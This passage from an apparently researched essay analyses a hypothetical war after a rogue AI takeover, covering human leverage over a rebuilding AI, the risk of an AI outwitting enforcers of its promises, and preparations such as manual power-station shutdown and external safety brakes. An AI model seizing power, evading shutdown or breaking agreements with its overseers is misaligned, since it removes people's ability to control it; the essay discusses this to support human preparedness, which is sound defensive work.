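People would lose this leverage as the AI rebuilt. Once the AI could produce 90 percent of its output without people, and people could destroy only 5 percent, their leverage would be 0.15, which would not be enough even if they again needed only a fifth of the resources. Mohseni mentions that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. A country that ran out of diesel would need horses again, but only until it got more fuel.

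People would see this coming and, like any side whose power is declining, would have a reason to strike early. A binding promise from the AI could make that unnecessary, but the promise would have to remain enforceable against an AI that might later outwit its enforcers. Mohseni advises making such arrangements while humans still have leverage. After a war, the most convincing guarantee would probably be human control of the AI's power supply, with enough guards and engineers to maintain that control, but people strong enough to demand this would already be close to full control.

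### Preparing in advance

Most of what would help survivors has to exist before the war. Gruetzemacher lists food, medicines and backup power among the priorities, and notes that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Governments have plans for keeping themselves running, but it is uncertain whether these would work on such a large scale. The RAND participants wanted communications they could trust, backup systems for food, finance and health care, and a channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. They also identified steps worth taking no matter who was behind an attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating compromised data centres.

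Some preparations would make AI easier to stop. Gruetzemacher suggests making it possible to shut down large power stations by hand, in a way no cyberattack could block, and requiring two people to be physically present to restart them. Microsoft wants the most consequential AI systems to have an external "safety brake" that could pause or end unauthorised activity. The company also calls for recovery plans, exercises for severe incidents and a point of contact in each country. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are already making contingency plans for a runaway AI. Survivors could use up-to-date records of where advanced chips are to work out which buildings to secure.

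Preparation would help people survive more than it would help them regain control. If the factions started with 20 times the human capacity and preparation cut human losses from 60 percent to 30, the factions would have to lose 96.5 percent of their capacity for humans to match them, instead of 98 percent. If humans were already going to come out ahead, the smaller losses would keep them ahead for about 11 months longer if the factions' capacity doubled every year, or two and a half months longer if it doubled every three months. The extra time could be enough to search the data centres in a region, but hardly those in the whole world.

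Gruetzemacher expects such preparations to bring a larger benefit before any war. Leaders who know their people could survive a long shutdown will be more willing to order one while a single AI is still getting out of control. An AI considering a takeover would also be less sure of success. A detailed public plan for retaking the world's data centres might provoke an early attack, but food stores and generators for waterworks are much less threatening.

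Those supplies would also help in a pandemic, a nuclear winter or a long power cut. Better backup power for clinics and waterworks would probably have saved some of the people who died in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria.
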